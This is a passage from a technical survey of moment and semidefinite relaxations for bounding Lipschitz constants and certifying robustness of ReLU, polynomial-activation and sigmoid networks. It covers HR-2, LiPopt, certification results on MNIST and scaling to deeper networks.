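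The times are only roughly comparable because they come from different solvers, but the SDP's bounds are clearly tighter. With 16 neurons, trying every on/off pattern took 4.8 seconds and gave the exact value, 175.24, so LiPopt-2's bound was 48% too high and the SDP's was 6% too high. For one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues prove that the SDP bound is at most 1.783 times the free-slope maximum. LiPopt-2 cannot have the same guarantee, since its bound is off by a factor of 2 on the four-neuron network above.

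A higher degree was impractical even on a network with eight hidden neurons, where LiPopt's own estimate of the running time for degree 3 was at least 200 hours. The network's cliques all share the 784 pixels, which leads to about 665 million products. Wang and colleagues could not run LiPopt on any of their deeper networks, where degree 2 gives no bound. The success on the 300–100 network therefore depended on pruning. On a fully connected network with 500 hidden neurons, Chen and colleagues report that LiPopt-3 ran out of memory, while their relaxation with second-order moments on small cliques still produced a bound.

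## Second-order moments for one hidden layer

Chen and colleagues designed that relaxation, called HR-2, for fully connected networks, where the standard sparse hierarchy fails because each slope condition involves the whole input. HR-2 uses second-order moments only on pairs of variables and first-order moments for everything else.

### Moving the dense part into a few equations

The slope condition $(u_j - \tfrac12)(a_j^\top x + b_j) \ge 0$ is dense only because it spells out the neuron's input, the *pre-activation*, in terms of all the pixels. Giving the pre-activations their own variables $z$ changes the Lipschitz problem to

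$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & t^\top A^\top \mathrm{diag}(u)\, c \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & u(u-1) = 0,\quad (u - \tfrac12)\,z \ge 0,\quad t^2 \le 1,\\
& (x - \bar x + \varepsilon)(x - \bar x - \varepsilon) \le 0,\quad (z - Ax - b)^2 = 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Each slope condition now involves two variables, $u_j$ and $z_j$. Only the equations that define $z$ are still dense. Chen and colleagues call a POP *nearly sparse* if it would be sparse without a few "bad" constraints. They keep the cliques that the other constraints allow and give each bad constraint only the lowest-order localising matrix, which is a single number.

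The cliques are the pairs $\{x_i, t_i\}$, one for each input, and $\{u_j, z_j\}$, one for each neuron. Their moment matrices have no entry for a product such as $x_1x_2$, which appears when one expands $(z_j - a_j^\top x - b_j)^2$. They have none for $t_iu_j$ either, although the objective consists of such products. HR-2 therefore adds one dense order-one matrix over all the variables. The full relaxation, as Chen and colleagues give it in the published paper, is

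$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & L_y\bigl(t^\top A^\top \mathrm{diag}(u)\, c\bigr) \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & L_y(1) = 1,\quad M_1(y) \succeq 0,\\
& L_y(z_j - a_j^\top x - b_j) = 0,\quad L_y\bigl((z_j - a_j^\top x - b_j)^2\bigr) = 0,\\
& M_2(y, \{x_i,t_i\}) \succeq 0,\quad M_1\bigl((1 - t_i^2)\,y\bigr) \succeq 0,\\
& M_1\bigl(-(x_i - \bar x_i + \varepsilon)(x_i - \bar x_i - \varepsilon)\,y\bigr) \succeq 0,\\
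& M_2(y, \{u_j,z_j\}) \succeq 0,\quad M_1\bigl(u_j(u_j-1)\,y\bigr) = 0,\quad M_1\bigl((u_j - \tfrac12)z_j\,y\bigr) \succeq 0,
\end{aligned}$$

for every input $i$ and every neuron $j$. The localising matrices in the last three lines use only the two variables of their clique, so they have side 3.

The relaxation includes the squared equation because the linear one constrains only first-order moments. Since $M_1(y)$ is positive semidefinite, a zero moment for the square forces the moment of $(z_j - a_j^\top x - b_j)\,w$ to be zero for every variable $w$, so we can replace $z_j$ by $a_j^\top x + b_j$ in any product of two variables. In particular, HR-2 implies every constraint of Shor's relaxation of the original problem, so its bound is never worse than Shor's.

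For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the sizes are as follows.

| | Number of matrices | Side |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dense order-one matrix in HR-2 | 1 | 2,569 |
| Order-two pair matrices in HR-2 | 1,284 | 6 |
| Dense order-two relaxation | 1 | 3,301,165 |

The problem has 2,568 variables, with 784 each for $x$ and $t$ and 500 each for $u$ and $z$. The order-one matrix has 3,301,165 moments. Each pair adds nine moments of degree three or four, 11,556 in total, so the second-order part adds very little to the number of unknowns.

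### The effect of the pair matrices

For a single neuron we can work out by hand what the second order contributes. At order one, the slope condition requires

$$L_y(u_jz_j) \ge \tfrac12 L_y(z_j).$$

At order two, the localising matrix also multiplies the condition by squares of linear polynomials in $u_j$ and $z_j$. Multiplying by $u_j^2$ and by $(1-u_j)^2$, and simplifying with $u_j^2 = u_j$, gives

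$$L_y(u_jz_j) \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_y(u_jz_j) \ge L_y(z_j).$$

At an actual input, $u_jz_j$ is the neuron's output, and these are the two ReLU inequalities. The order-one condition is only their average.

Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation is 1 throughout the box. Then $L_y(u_jz_j) = L_y(u_j)$, and the true slope is 1. Shor's relaxation only requires the slope to average at least $\tfrac12$, while HR-2 forces it to be 1. In a small box many neurons never switch, so the second-order conditions should help most with local Lipschitz constants. (Both inequalities are quadratic, so one could also add them to Shor's relaxation directly.)

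### Valid bounds without guaranteed convergence

HR stands for "heuristic relaxation", but the HR-2 bound is valid for the same reason as in the full hierarchy, because the moments of every feasible point satisfy all the HR-2 conditions. The method is heuristic because there is no theorem on how close its bound is to that of the full hierarchy.

Chen and colleagues sketch an argument for why the bad constraints need no higher-order matrices. They replace the order-two pair matrices with matrices of order $d$ and suppose that, as $d$ grows, the optimal moments converge to the moments of a measure $\mu$. Under $\mu$, the average of $(z_j - a_j^\top x - b_j)^2$ is zero. Because a square is never negative, $z = Ax + b$ must hold $\mu$-almost everywhere, as it would if the relaxation included all the higher-order conditions.

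The argument is weak where it assumes that a single measure exists, because the matrices of order $d$ guarantee a measure only on each pair. Products of variables from different pairs appear only in the order-one matrix, however large $d$ is, and the objective consists of such products.

The four-neuron network for which LiPopt needed degree three shows that the gap can remain at every order. Its objective is

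$$(u_1 - u_3)(t_1+t_2) + (u_2 - u_4)(t_1 - t_2),$$

with maximum 2. On a box around the origin, set every $x_i$ and $z_j$ to zero, let each $t_i$ be $1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let each $u_j$ be 0 or 1 with probability one half. Every pair then has a genuine distribution, which passes the conditions of every order. To choose the remaining moments, write $s_j = 2u_j - 1$ and represent the variables by unit vectors in the plane:

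$$t_1 = (1,0),\quad t_2 = (0,1),\quad s_1 = -s_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),\quad s_2 = -s_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1).$$

Let the moment of each product be the dot product of the two vectors. A table of dot products is always positive semidefinite, so the order-one condition holds too. The objective becomes

$$s_1\cdot(t_1+t_2) + s_2\cdot(t_1-t_2) = 2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83,$$

which is also the value of Shor's relaxation. HR-$d$ therefore gives 2.83 on this network for every $d$. LiPopt-3 gives the exact value 2, because its products can combine both entries of $t$ with a slope.

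A moment matrix over $t_1$, $t_2$ and one slope would add the missing information. In 2021, Chen and colleagues generalised HR-2 to a *sublevel hierarchy*, in which the user chooses subsets of the variables and adds the next order's matrices only for those. The size of the subsets is the *level* and their number is the *depth*, and both can be increased as far as memory allows. Earlier work on power grids had made a similar compromise, using order two on cliques below a size threshold and order one on the rest.

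### Random networks

Chen and colleagues first compared HR-2 with LiPopt on the same random banded networks as in the earlier LiPopt results, with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons. They call the band width the network's "sparsity", so a larger sparsity value means a denser network. The table adds HR-2 and the band width 60 to the earlier results.

| Band width | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | Sampling |
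|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1.45; 3 s | 1.55; 2 s | 1.43; 128 s | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.05; 8 s | 2.86; 10 s | out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41; 9 s | 3.85; 21 s | out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68; 10 s | 4.68; 71 s | out of memory | 1.86 |

On the densest network, HR-2's bound is 1.44 times the sampled value and LiPopt-3's is 2.5 times. From width 20 to width 80, HR-2's time roughly triples, while LiPopt-3's grows almost thirtyfold. Zero weights do not shrink HR-2's matrices, and LiPopt does better when there are few connections. Averaged over ten networks per width, LiPopt-3 gave slightly tighter bounds than HR-2 at the smallest widths, and at width 10 it was also faster.

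These "global" constants are for a box of radius 10 around the origin rather than the whole space. Chen and colleagues limited the box for numerical reasons.

Shor's relaxation gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2 on these networks in less time, so HR-2's lead over LiPopt in the table is mostly due to the order-one matrix. The second-order moments matter more for the local constants on boxes of radius 0.1, where HR-2 was strictly tighter than Shor's relaxation for band widths above 40 and took about five times as long.

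### A trained digit classifier

The largest test used SDP-NN, a fully connected MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons. It comes from *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) and is apparently the one their later paper calls Grad-NN. The bounds below are for the score of a single class. LiPopt-3 ran out of memory in both cases.

| | HR-2 | Shor's relaxation | Sampling |
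|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Global | 14.56; 12,246 s | 17.85; 2,869 s | 9.69 |
| Local | 12.70; 20,596 s | 16.07; 4,217 s | 8.20 |

On this network the second-order moments improve the global bound as well. HR-2 removes about 40% of the gap between Shor's bound and the sampled value, both globally and locally. Chen and colleagues suggest that the random networks were too small to show a global difference. The true constant lies between the sampled value and the HR-2 bound, so HR-2 overestimates it by at most 50% globally and 55% locally.

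With the pair matrices, the solver took 3.4 hours for the global bound and 5.7 hours for the local one on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, compared with 48 and 70 minutes for Shor's relaxation. These matrices add only 0.35% to the number of moments, but they made the solver four to five times slower.

### One set of constants for ten thousand images

Computing local constants for each image would take hours per pair of classes, so Chen and colleagues reused constants from one box that contains all the images.

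They tried this first on a two-class problem. They trained an 80–80 network to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2, and for each method computed one constant $L$ on the box of radius 3 around the origin. They then tested a million random points from the box of radius 2.9, so that changes of up to 0.1 would stay inside the larger box. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, HR-2 certified 87.51% of the points and LiPopt-3 certified 69.03%. At $\varepsilon = 0.04$, HR-2 certified 49.89% and LiPopt-3 0.15%. A point's certificate depends only on $\varepsilon L$, so these shares imply that LiPopt-3's constant was about two and a half times as large as HR-2's.

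The shares are less informative about the classifier itself. If the test points were drawn uniformly from the box, a typical one lay about 15 units from the origin, far from all the training data.

For SDP-NN, the region was the box of radius 2 around the all-zero image. The ten classes form 45 pairs, each with one constant, because swapping the two classes only changes the sign of the difference. The constants range from 7.36 to 10.23. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an image is certified if its predicted class leads each of the others by more than $0.1\,L$, which is between 0.74 and 1.02 depending on the pair. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 98.80% were certified at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 90.18% at 0.05 and 67.63% at 0.1.

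Once the 45 programs are solved, each image needs only one run of the network and nine comparisons. If each constant took 3.4 hours to compute, like the global bound above, all 45 would take just over six days, which averages 55 seconds per test image. The per-image SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues takes about 25 minutes per image, so the whole test set would take 174 days.

In exchange, the constant must bound the steepest slope anywhere in the region, including at inputs that look nothing like a digit. The per-image SDP certified 80% of 1,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on what appears to be the same network, over 12 percentage points more than the reused constants, even though it is only a first-order relaxation. The region was also larger than necessary. It ran from $-2$ to $2$ in each pixel, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a box from $-0.1$ to $1.1$ would contain every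 image with every allowed change.

Raghunathan and colleagues had already reused bounds across inputs. The gradient bound they used to train SDP-NN leaves the slopes free, so it depends only on the weights, and one SDP per pair of classes is enough for all inputs. Each SDP took about ten minutes to solve, and the whole model took around eight hours. The resulting bound guarantees that no attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ causes more than 35% error. Chen and colleagues present their 67% as a small improvement on the 65% accuracy this implies, and credit the exact encoding of the slopes.

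However, the 65% counts images that the network classifies correctly throughout the box, while Chen and colleagues' criterion only requires the prediction to stay the same, even if it is wrong. Some misclassified images must meet their criterion, because 98.80% of images passed at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ although SDP-NN has a test error of 4.2% without any attack. Some of the improvement at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ may therefore come from the different criterion.

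SDP-NN is also a favourable case, because its training penalised the gradient bound for every pair of classes. On LP-NN, a network of the same shape trained for a linear relaxation, the gradient bound failed to certify 93% of images. HR-2's constants should be tighter than the gradient bound on LP-NN too, but Chen and colleagues report no certification results for a digit network trained differently from SDP-NN.

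### Objections in peer review

NeurIPS published both the paper by Chen and colleagues and its reviews. The most critical reviewer objected that a table of Lipschitz bounds shows little without a test on a task such as certification, and saw no clear advantage in bounds that were tighter but took much longer to compute. In their reply, Chen and colleagues promised certification experiments, and the published paper includes the two described above. The reply did not persuade the reviewer, who lowered the score from 4 to 3.

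Another reviewer considered such tests unnecessary, because applications of Lipschitz bounds depend on the tightness that the paper measures. This reviewer also accepted the small networks, arguing that verification is much harder than training. Others were more concerned about size and depth, since the method is built for quadratic problems and therefore for one hidden layer. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, asked how long the method would take on a standard image network such as AlexNet. Chen and colleagues answered that networks of that size were out of reach, and that they knew of no competing method with similar guarantees that could handle them. In the final assessment, the area chair described the contribution as "an impractical exact solver and a heuristic" but still called the paper valuable, mainly for its treatment of the chain rule.

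The area chair also asked whether one could prove how far the bound is from the true constant. They replied that this is difficult and that most known guarantees for the hierarchy are very pessimistic. There is general reason to expect this, because *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves strong inapproximability results for the Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks.

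HR-2 does have a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues later proved that the SDP with free slopes gives a bound at most 1.783 times the free-slope maximum. HR-2 includes all the constraints of that SDP, so the same is true of its bound. But the free-slope maximum can be well above the true Lipschitz constant, particularly on a small box where most slopes are fixed.

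## Two or more hidden layers: the rising degree of the objective

With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz objective is quadratic, and HR-2's order-one matrix contains all the moments it needs. With two hidden layers, the objective is

$$t^\top A_1^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_1)\, A_2^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_2)\, c \;=\; \sum_{i,j,k} (A_1)_{ji}\,(A_2)_{kj}\,c_k\; t_i\,u_{1j}\,u_{2k}.$$

The objective has one cubic term for each path from an input $i$ through a neuron $j$ of the first hidden layer and a neuron $k$ of the second. The order-one matrix contains products of at most two variables, and each order-two matrix covers only one pair of variables. The moment of $t_i u_{1j} u_{2k}$ therefore appears nowhere in HR-2, so the relaxation cannot express the objective.

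### Three repairs

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues describe three ways to supply the missing moments. Here $n_0$ is the number of inputs and $n_i$ is the number of neurons in hidden layer $i$.

The first is lifting, which introduces a new variable $s_{jk} = u_{1j}u_{2k}$ for each pair of neurons. This makes the objective quadratic in $t$ and $s$, but adds $n_1n_2$ variables and as many equations. Two layers with 100 neurons each require 10,000 new variables, and Chen and colleagues say that no SDP solver can handle matrices of that size. The SDP baseline of Latorre and colleagues uses the same lifting, which would add 30,000 variables on their 300–100 digit network. But if the 95% pruning affected all layers equally, only about 1,500 of these products occur in the objective, which may be why the SDP could run.

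The second repair adds a small piece of the order-two moment matrix for every cubic term, with rows for $1$, $t_i$ and the product $u_{1j}u_{2k}$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}
1 & L_y(t_i) & L_y(u_{1j}u_{2k}) \\
L_y(t_i) & L_y(t_i^2) & L_y(t_iu_{1j}u_{2k}) \\
L_y(u_{1j}u_{2k}) & L_y(t_iu_{1j}u_{2k}) & L_y(u_{1j}^2u_{2k}^2)
\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The third repair uses fewer but larger matrices, one for each neuron $k$ of the second hidden layer. The rows of each matrix are indexed by $1$, all the $t_i$, and all the products $u_{1j}u_{2k}$ with that $k$, so its side is $1 + n_0 + n_1$. Each matrix contains the second repair's smaller matrices for the same $k$, so the third repair is at least as tight as the second.

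| | 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10 | 100 inputs, two layers of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lifting: new variables | 400 | 10,000 |
| One matrix of side 3 per cubic term | 16,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One matrix per neuron of the second layer | 10 of side 81 | 100 of side 201 |

Lifting adds many more moments than variables, because each new variable gets a row in the dense order-one matrix. On the smaller network in the table, that matrix grows from side 221 to side 621 and gains 168,600 moments. The small matrices add only 16,400 new moments and the larger ones 24,200.

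All three repairs also need the equation $u_{1j}^2u_{2k}^2 = u_{1j}u_{2k}$, which holds at every feasible point because slopes are 0 or 1. The relaxation printed in the appendix does not include it. Without it, the bottom right entry of the small matrix has no upper limit, the cubic moment can grow with that entry, and the bound is infinite. Chen and colleagues report finite bounds, so their program must have restricted this entry in some way. The lifted problem needs $s_{jk}^2 = s_{jk}$ for the same reason.

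### What the repairs lose on three neurons

Even with that equation, the small matrices are a weak description of a cubic term. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite. In it, both neurons are active a quarter of the time, yet $t_iu_{1j}u_{2k}$ averages $\tfrac12$. Since $t_i$ is at most 1, the true average cannot exceed $\tfrac14$.

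To see the effect on a bound, take the network from the first example, with $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$. Its objective is

$$w\,v_1(t_1+t_2) - w\,v_2(t_1-t_2),$$

and the maximum on a box around the origin is 2. Lifting adds two variables here, the second repair adds four matrices of side 3, and the third adds one matrix of side 5. For the second repair, let $w$ always be 1, let each $v_j$ be 1 three quarters of the time, and let $t_1$ and $t_2$ have averages 0 and $\sqrt3/2$. The small matrices then allow each term with $t_1$ to contribute $\sqrt3/4$ and each term with $t_2$ to contribute $\sqrt3/2$, which adds up to about 2.60.

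| Method | Bound |
|---|---:|
| Exact | 2 |
| LiPopt-3 | 2 |
| Lifting, with $s^2 = s$ | 2.41 |
| One matrix per neuron of the second layer | 2.41 |
| One matrix per cubic term | 2.60 |

LiPopt-3 is exact because its products combine all three variables of a term. The four inequalities

$$\begin{aligned}
w v_1 t_2 &\le w v_1, & w v_1 t_1 &\le w(1 + t_1 - v_1),\\
w v_2 t_2 &\le w v_2, & -w v_2 t_1 &\le w(1 - t_1 - v_2)
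\end{aligned}$$

add up to the bound $2w \le 2$. In each of them, the right side minus the left is a product of three nonnegative factors, such as $w v_1(1-t_2)$. All the moments in these inequalities are available once the cubic ones are, so one could add them to any of the three repairs at little cost.

### Measurements with two hidden layers

Chen and colleagues again tested random banded networks. In the table, HR-1 is the relaxation with the dense order-one matrix and the small matrices for the cubic terms, but without the order-two pair matrices of HR-2. The network has 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons. Each entry gives the global bound and the solver's time.

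| Band width | HR-1 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | Sampling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.50; 271 s | 0.56; 4 s | 0.29; 322 s | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1.16; 166 s | 1.68; 5 s | 0.85; 28,034 s | 0.48 |
| 60 | 1.82; 175 s | 3.01; 8 s | out of memory | 0.61 |
| 80 | 2.05; 174 s | 3.57; 6 s | out of memory | 0.62 |

On the most connected network, HR-1 improves on LiPopt-3 by more than 40%, but takes almost thirty times as long. LiPopt-4 is much tighter than both on the networks where it runs. HR-1's time does not grow with the band width, which is consistent with it adding the same 16,000 matrices whatever the weights are.

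The relaxation takes much longer to solve with a second hidden layer. On the network with 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons, HR-2 took ten seconds at band width 80 and gave a bound 1.44 times the sampled value. On the two-layer network, which has fewer inputs and neurons, HR-1 took three minutes and gave a bound 3.3 times the sampled value. Part of that gap may come from the sampling, since random points can miss the steepest gradient.

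Averaged over ten networks per setting, HR-2 gave worse bounds than LiPopt-3 on networks with ten inputs and two layers of ten neurons. LiPopt's cubic products would be expected to matter most in small networks like these, as in the three-neuron example. With 20 or more inputs, HR-2 was tighter than LiPopt-3 at every band width above 10. For local Lipschitz constants on boxes of radius 0.1, HR-2 was strictly tighter than HR-1 at band widths above 40 and took about three times as long.

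### Matrix size as layers are added

With $m$ hidden layers, the objective has degree $m+1$, so the lowest usable order is half of $m+1$, rounded up. For a fully connected network, the objective has $n_0n_1\cdots n_m$ terms. The table gives the sizes for 100 inputs and layers of 100 neurons. It counts only $t$ and the slopes as variables and omits the inputs and activations that the exact slope conditions need. The last column is the memory for one copy of the dense moment matrix at eight bytes per entry.

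| Hidden layers | Lowest order | Terms in the objective | Side of the dense matrix | Memory |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | $10^4$ | 201 | 0.3 MB |
| 2 | 2 | $10^6$ | 45,451 | 17 GB |
| 3 | 2 | $10^8$ | 80,601 | 52 GB |
| 4 | 3 | $10^{10}$ | 21,084,251 | 3.6 PB |

A third hidden layer only adds variables, which roughly triples the memory, but a fourth also raises the relaxation order, which multiplies the memory by almost 70,000.

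Splitting the variables into cliques hardly helps, because every term of the objective contains one variable from each layer. The correlative graph therefore joins each variable to all the variables of the other layers, but to none in its own. Two inputs and two neurons of the same hidden layer form a cycle of length four without a chord. Making the graph chordal requires joining either the two inputs or the two neurons, and the same choice arises for any two layers. As a result, in all layers but one, every two variables must be joined. The largest clique then consists of all the variables of $m$ layers and one variable of the remaining layer, and no other way of adding edges makes it smaller.

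For two hidden layers of 100, this gives 100 cliques of 201 variables. The largest matrix shrinks from 45,451 rows to 20,503, but the 100 matrices of that size together have twenty times as many entries as the dense matrix. These figures are a best case because the slope conditions join still more variables.

Further lifting does not avoid the growth either. With three hidden layers, a term has four factors, and new variables for the products $t_iu_{1j}$ and $u_{2k}u_{3l}$ make it quadratic. For layers of width 100, this adds 20,000 variables. With four hidden layers, a term has five factors, so one of the two new variables must stand for a product of at least three factors, and there are a million such products. Each new variable adds a row to the order-one matrix of the lifted problem. The dense higher-order matrix already has a row for the same product, so lifting keeps only some of the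 dense matrix's rows. At this width, it keeps 10,301 of 45,451 rows for two hidden layers and 20,401 of 80,601 for three.

The second repair does no better, because it needs as many small matrices as there are terms. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons would need $10^8$ of them. More generally, any relaxation with a separate moment for each term of the expanded objective has at least $n_0n_1\cdots n_m$ unknowns.

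### Accumulating the gradient layer by layer

This growth is a consequence of multiplying out the objective. Backpropagation computes the same gradient without doing so, by passing one vector back through the network. The Lipschitz problem can use the same vectors as variables. Start with $g_m = u_m c$, where vectors again multiply coordinate by coordinate, and for each earlier layer set

$$g_i = u_i\,h_i, \qquad h_i = A_{i+1}^\top g_{i+1}.$$

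The objective is then $t^\top A_1^\top g_1$. The objective and every equation are quadratic, so the Lipschitz problem is exactly a QCQP at any depth. The first $m-1$ layers need one new variable per neuron, so two layers of 100 neurons need 100 new variables instead of 10,000. With 100 inputs and layers of this width, the order-one matrix over $t$, the slopes and the $g_i$ has side 401, 601 and 801 for two, three and four hidden layers. Wang and colleagues keep the degree at two in a similar way, but work forwards from the input.

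The saving comes at the cost of a looser relaxation. Since $u^2 = u$, each new variable satisfies $g(g - h) = 0$. This is the ReLU equation without its two inequalities, which do not hold here because $h$ may be negative when the neuron is on. For any one neuron, the order-one relaxation therefore allows

$$L_y(g) \le \tfrac12\Bigl(L_y(h) + \sqrt{L_y(h^2)}\Bigr),$$

just as it did for a single ReLU.

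A network with one input shows the loss. Let $z_1 = z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$. The objective is

$$t\,\bigl(v_1(w_1+w_2) + v_2(w_1-w_2)\bigr),$$

with maximum 2. On a box around the origin, set $t$ and $w_1$ to 1, and let $w_2$ be 1 two thirds of the time. The sum $w_1+w_2$ then averages $\tfrac53$ and its square averages 3, so the relaxation allows a contribution of $\tfrac12(\tfrac53+\sqrt3) \approx 1.70$ from the first neuron. The difference $w_1-w_2$ and its square both average $\tfrac13$, which allows another 0.46. The bound is therefore at least 2.15. Neither $w_1+w_2$ nor $w_1-w_2$ is ever negative under these slopes, so the true contributions are at most $\tfrac53$ and $\tfrac13$.

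Interval bounds on $h$ recover part of the difference. They show that $w_1+w_2$ cannot be negative, which limits the first contribution to $\tfrac53$, but $w_1-w_2$ could be negative for other slopes. Inequalities on the separate products recover all of it. At $t = 1$,

$$v_1w_1 \le 1, \qquad v_1w_2 \le w_2, \qquad v_2w_1 \le v_2, \qquad -v_2w_2 \le 1 - v_2 - w_2$$

add up to exactly 2, and $t = -1$ gives less. With two hidden layers, the order-one matrix still has an entry for each $v_jw_k$, so one can add these inequalities. With three, $g_1$ is a sum of products of three slopes, and the matrix has no entries for those products. An overestimate in one layer also enlarges the second moments from which the next layer starts, so the loss can build up with depth.

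For the Lipschitz problem, depth therefore raises the degree only if the relaxation includes a moment for every path. The accumulated form keeps the matrices small but discards the information that higher-order moments of separate slopes would provide.

### Networks with polynomial activations

Each layer adds one to the degree in the Lipschitz problem, but can multiply the degree in networks whose activation function is a polynomial. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies activations of the form $z^d$. With $m$ hidden layers, the scores are polynomials in the input with degree $d^m$, or $2^m$ when each neuron squares its pre-activation.

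One can therefore eliminate all the hidden variables and optimise over the input alone. (This is impossible for ReLU, because the output is not a polynomial in the input.) With square activations and $m$ hidden layers, the lowest usable order is then $2^{m-1}$. For a network with only ten inputs, the dense moment matrix has side 66 with two hidden layers, 1,001 with three and 43,758 with four. If one keeps the hidden activations as variables, each layer adds only the quadratic equations $h_i = (A_ih_{i-1}+b_i)^2$, and the margin problem is a QCQP at any depth, as it is for ReLU. Elimination gives the smaller relaxation for networks with few inputs and few layers, while keeping the variables gives the smaller one for deep networks.

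Alexandr and colleagues use *homotopy continuation* instead of moment relaxations to compute the Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary, the set where two classes have equal scores. The nearest boundary point solves a system of polynomial equations. Homotopy continuation finds all complex solutions of this system by deforming a system with known solutions into it. The distance to the nearest real solution is the exact radius within which the prediction cannot change.

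The work grows with the number of complex solutions. For a typical input, this number is the *Euclidean distance degree* of the boundary. If every hidden layer has at least as many neurons as the $n$ inputs, and the weights are generic, it equals

$$D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D-1)^i, \qquad D = d^m.$$

With square activations and three inputs, this gives 6 for one hidden layer, 52 for two and 456 for three. With the 784 pixels of a digit image as inputs, it gives 1,568 for one hidden layer and more than $10^{374}$ for two.

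Narrow layers reduce the number of complex solutions even though the degree stays the same. With three inputs and hidden layers of three and two neurons, Alexandr and colleagues computed 36 solutions instead of 52. With two inputs and hidden layers of two, one and one neurons, there are 16 instead of 64. Most of the complex solutions are not real. For random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, the expected number of real solutions grows at most like $d^{n/2}$ for fixed $n$, while the number of complex solutions grows like $d^n$. Homotopy continuation still has to follow the nonreal solutions.

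### Later work on deeper networks

Chen and colleagues left certificates for high-degree objectives to future research. No later work appears to bound the Lipschitz constants of networks with more than two hidden layers using moments of order two or higher. In their book *Sparse Polynomial Optimization: Theory and Practice* (2022), Magron and Wang present the 2020 method again for networks with several hidden layers. For the sublevel hierarchy of 2021, Chen and colleagues ran their Lipschitz experiments on random networks with only one hidden layer. On a network with 30 variables, Shor's relaxation gave a global bound of 0.72. Second-order matrices on subsets of six variables lowered it to 0.69, which matched the best known value, but increased the solver's time from 0.1 to 4.2 seconds. Local constants were harder to bound, and their gap to the best known value grew with the size of the network.

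Wang and colleagues object to the polynomial approach itself. Maximising a general polynomial over a cube includes the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph, no two of which are connected, and no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that problem within a constant factor unless P = NP. The free-slope Lipschitz problem with one hidden layer has such an algorithm, so treating it as a general POP ignores structure that makes it easier. They prove nothing comparable for deeper networks, and their objection applies less to LiPopt and HR-2, which exploit the particular form of the network's polynomial.

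Work on deeper networks has mostly turned to other methods. Jordan and Dimakis compute exact local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks by mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case, and they can relax the integer program to an LP when that is too slow. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and bound them recursively with SDPs. These SDPs describe each activation function by quadratic constraints, so they don't involve moments of products of slopes from different layers. LipSDP, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents among convex relaxations, uses the same kind of constraints.

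## Sparse certificates for deep and equilibrium networks

The margin problem, unlike the expanded Lipschitz problem, stays quadratic at any depth, so a second-order relaxation of a deep network is possible if its cliques are small. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) built such relaxations for deep networks with narrow layers and extended them to sigmoid and tanh activations. An equilibrium network acts as a network of unlimited depth, but its single hidden state solves an equation, so one set of constraints is enough to describe it.

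### Polynomial bounds on sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function $\phi(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from $-1$ to 1 in the same way. No finite set of polynomial conditions describes either graph exactly. Newton and Papachristodoulou enclose the graph between two crossing lines instead. For the sigmoid, the lines $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 s$ give the condition

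$$(\phi - \tfrac12)(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 s - \phi) \ge 0,$$

which they call a *sector constraint*. It holds when $\phi$ lies between the two lines, whichever of them is on top. The constraint is exact at $s = 0$ but very loose further out.

Two sectors fit the curve much better. The lines of the right-hand sector cross at a chosen point of the curve, $(a, \phi(a))$ with $a > 0$. One of them also passes through the right end of the curve, which comes from interval arithmetic, and the other touches the curve at a point to the left of $a$. The left-hand sector is the mirror image. For inputs between $-4$ and 4 and $a = 2$, the constraints and the interval bounds on $\phi$ allow these values:

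| Input $s$ | Sigmoid | One sector | Two sectors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.473 to 0.527 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 to 0.750 | 0.677 to 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 to 0.982 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.500 to 0.982 | 0.931 to 0.982 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.500 to 0.982 | 0.982 |

The second sector doubles the number of inequalities per neuron. The hierarchy converges to the true maximum for ReLU, but for sigmoid and tanh it converges to the maximum over the enclosure. Unlike the relaxation gap, the resulting error cannot be removed by raising the order.

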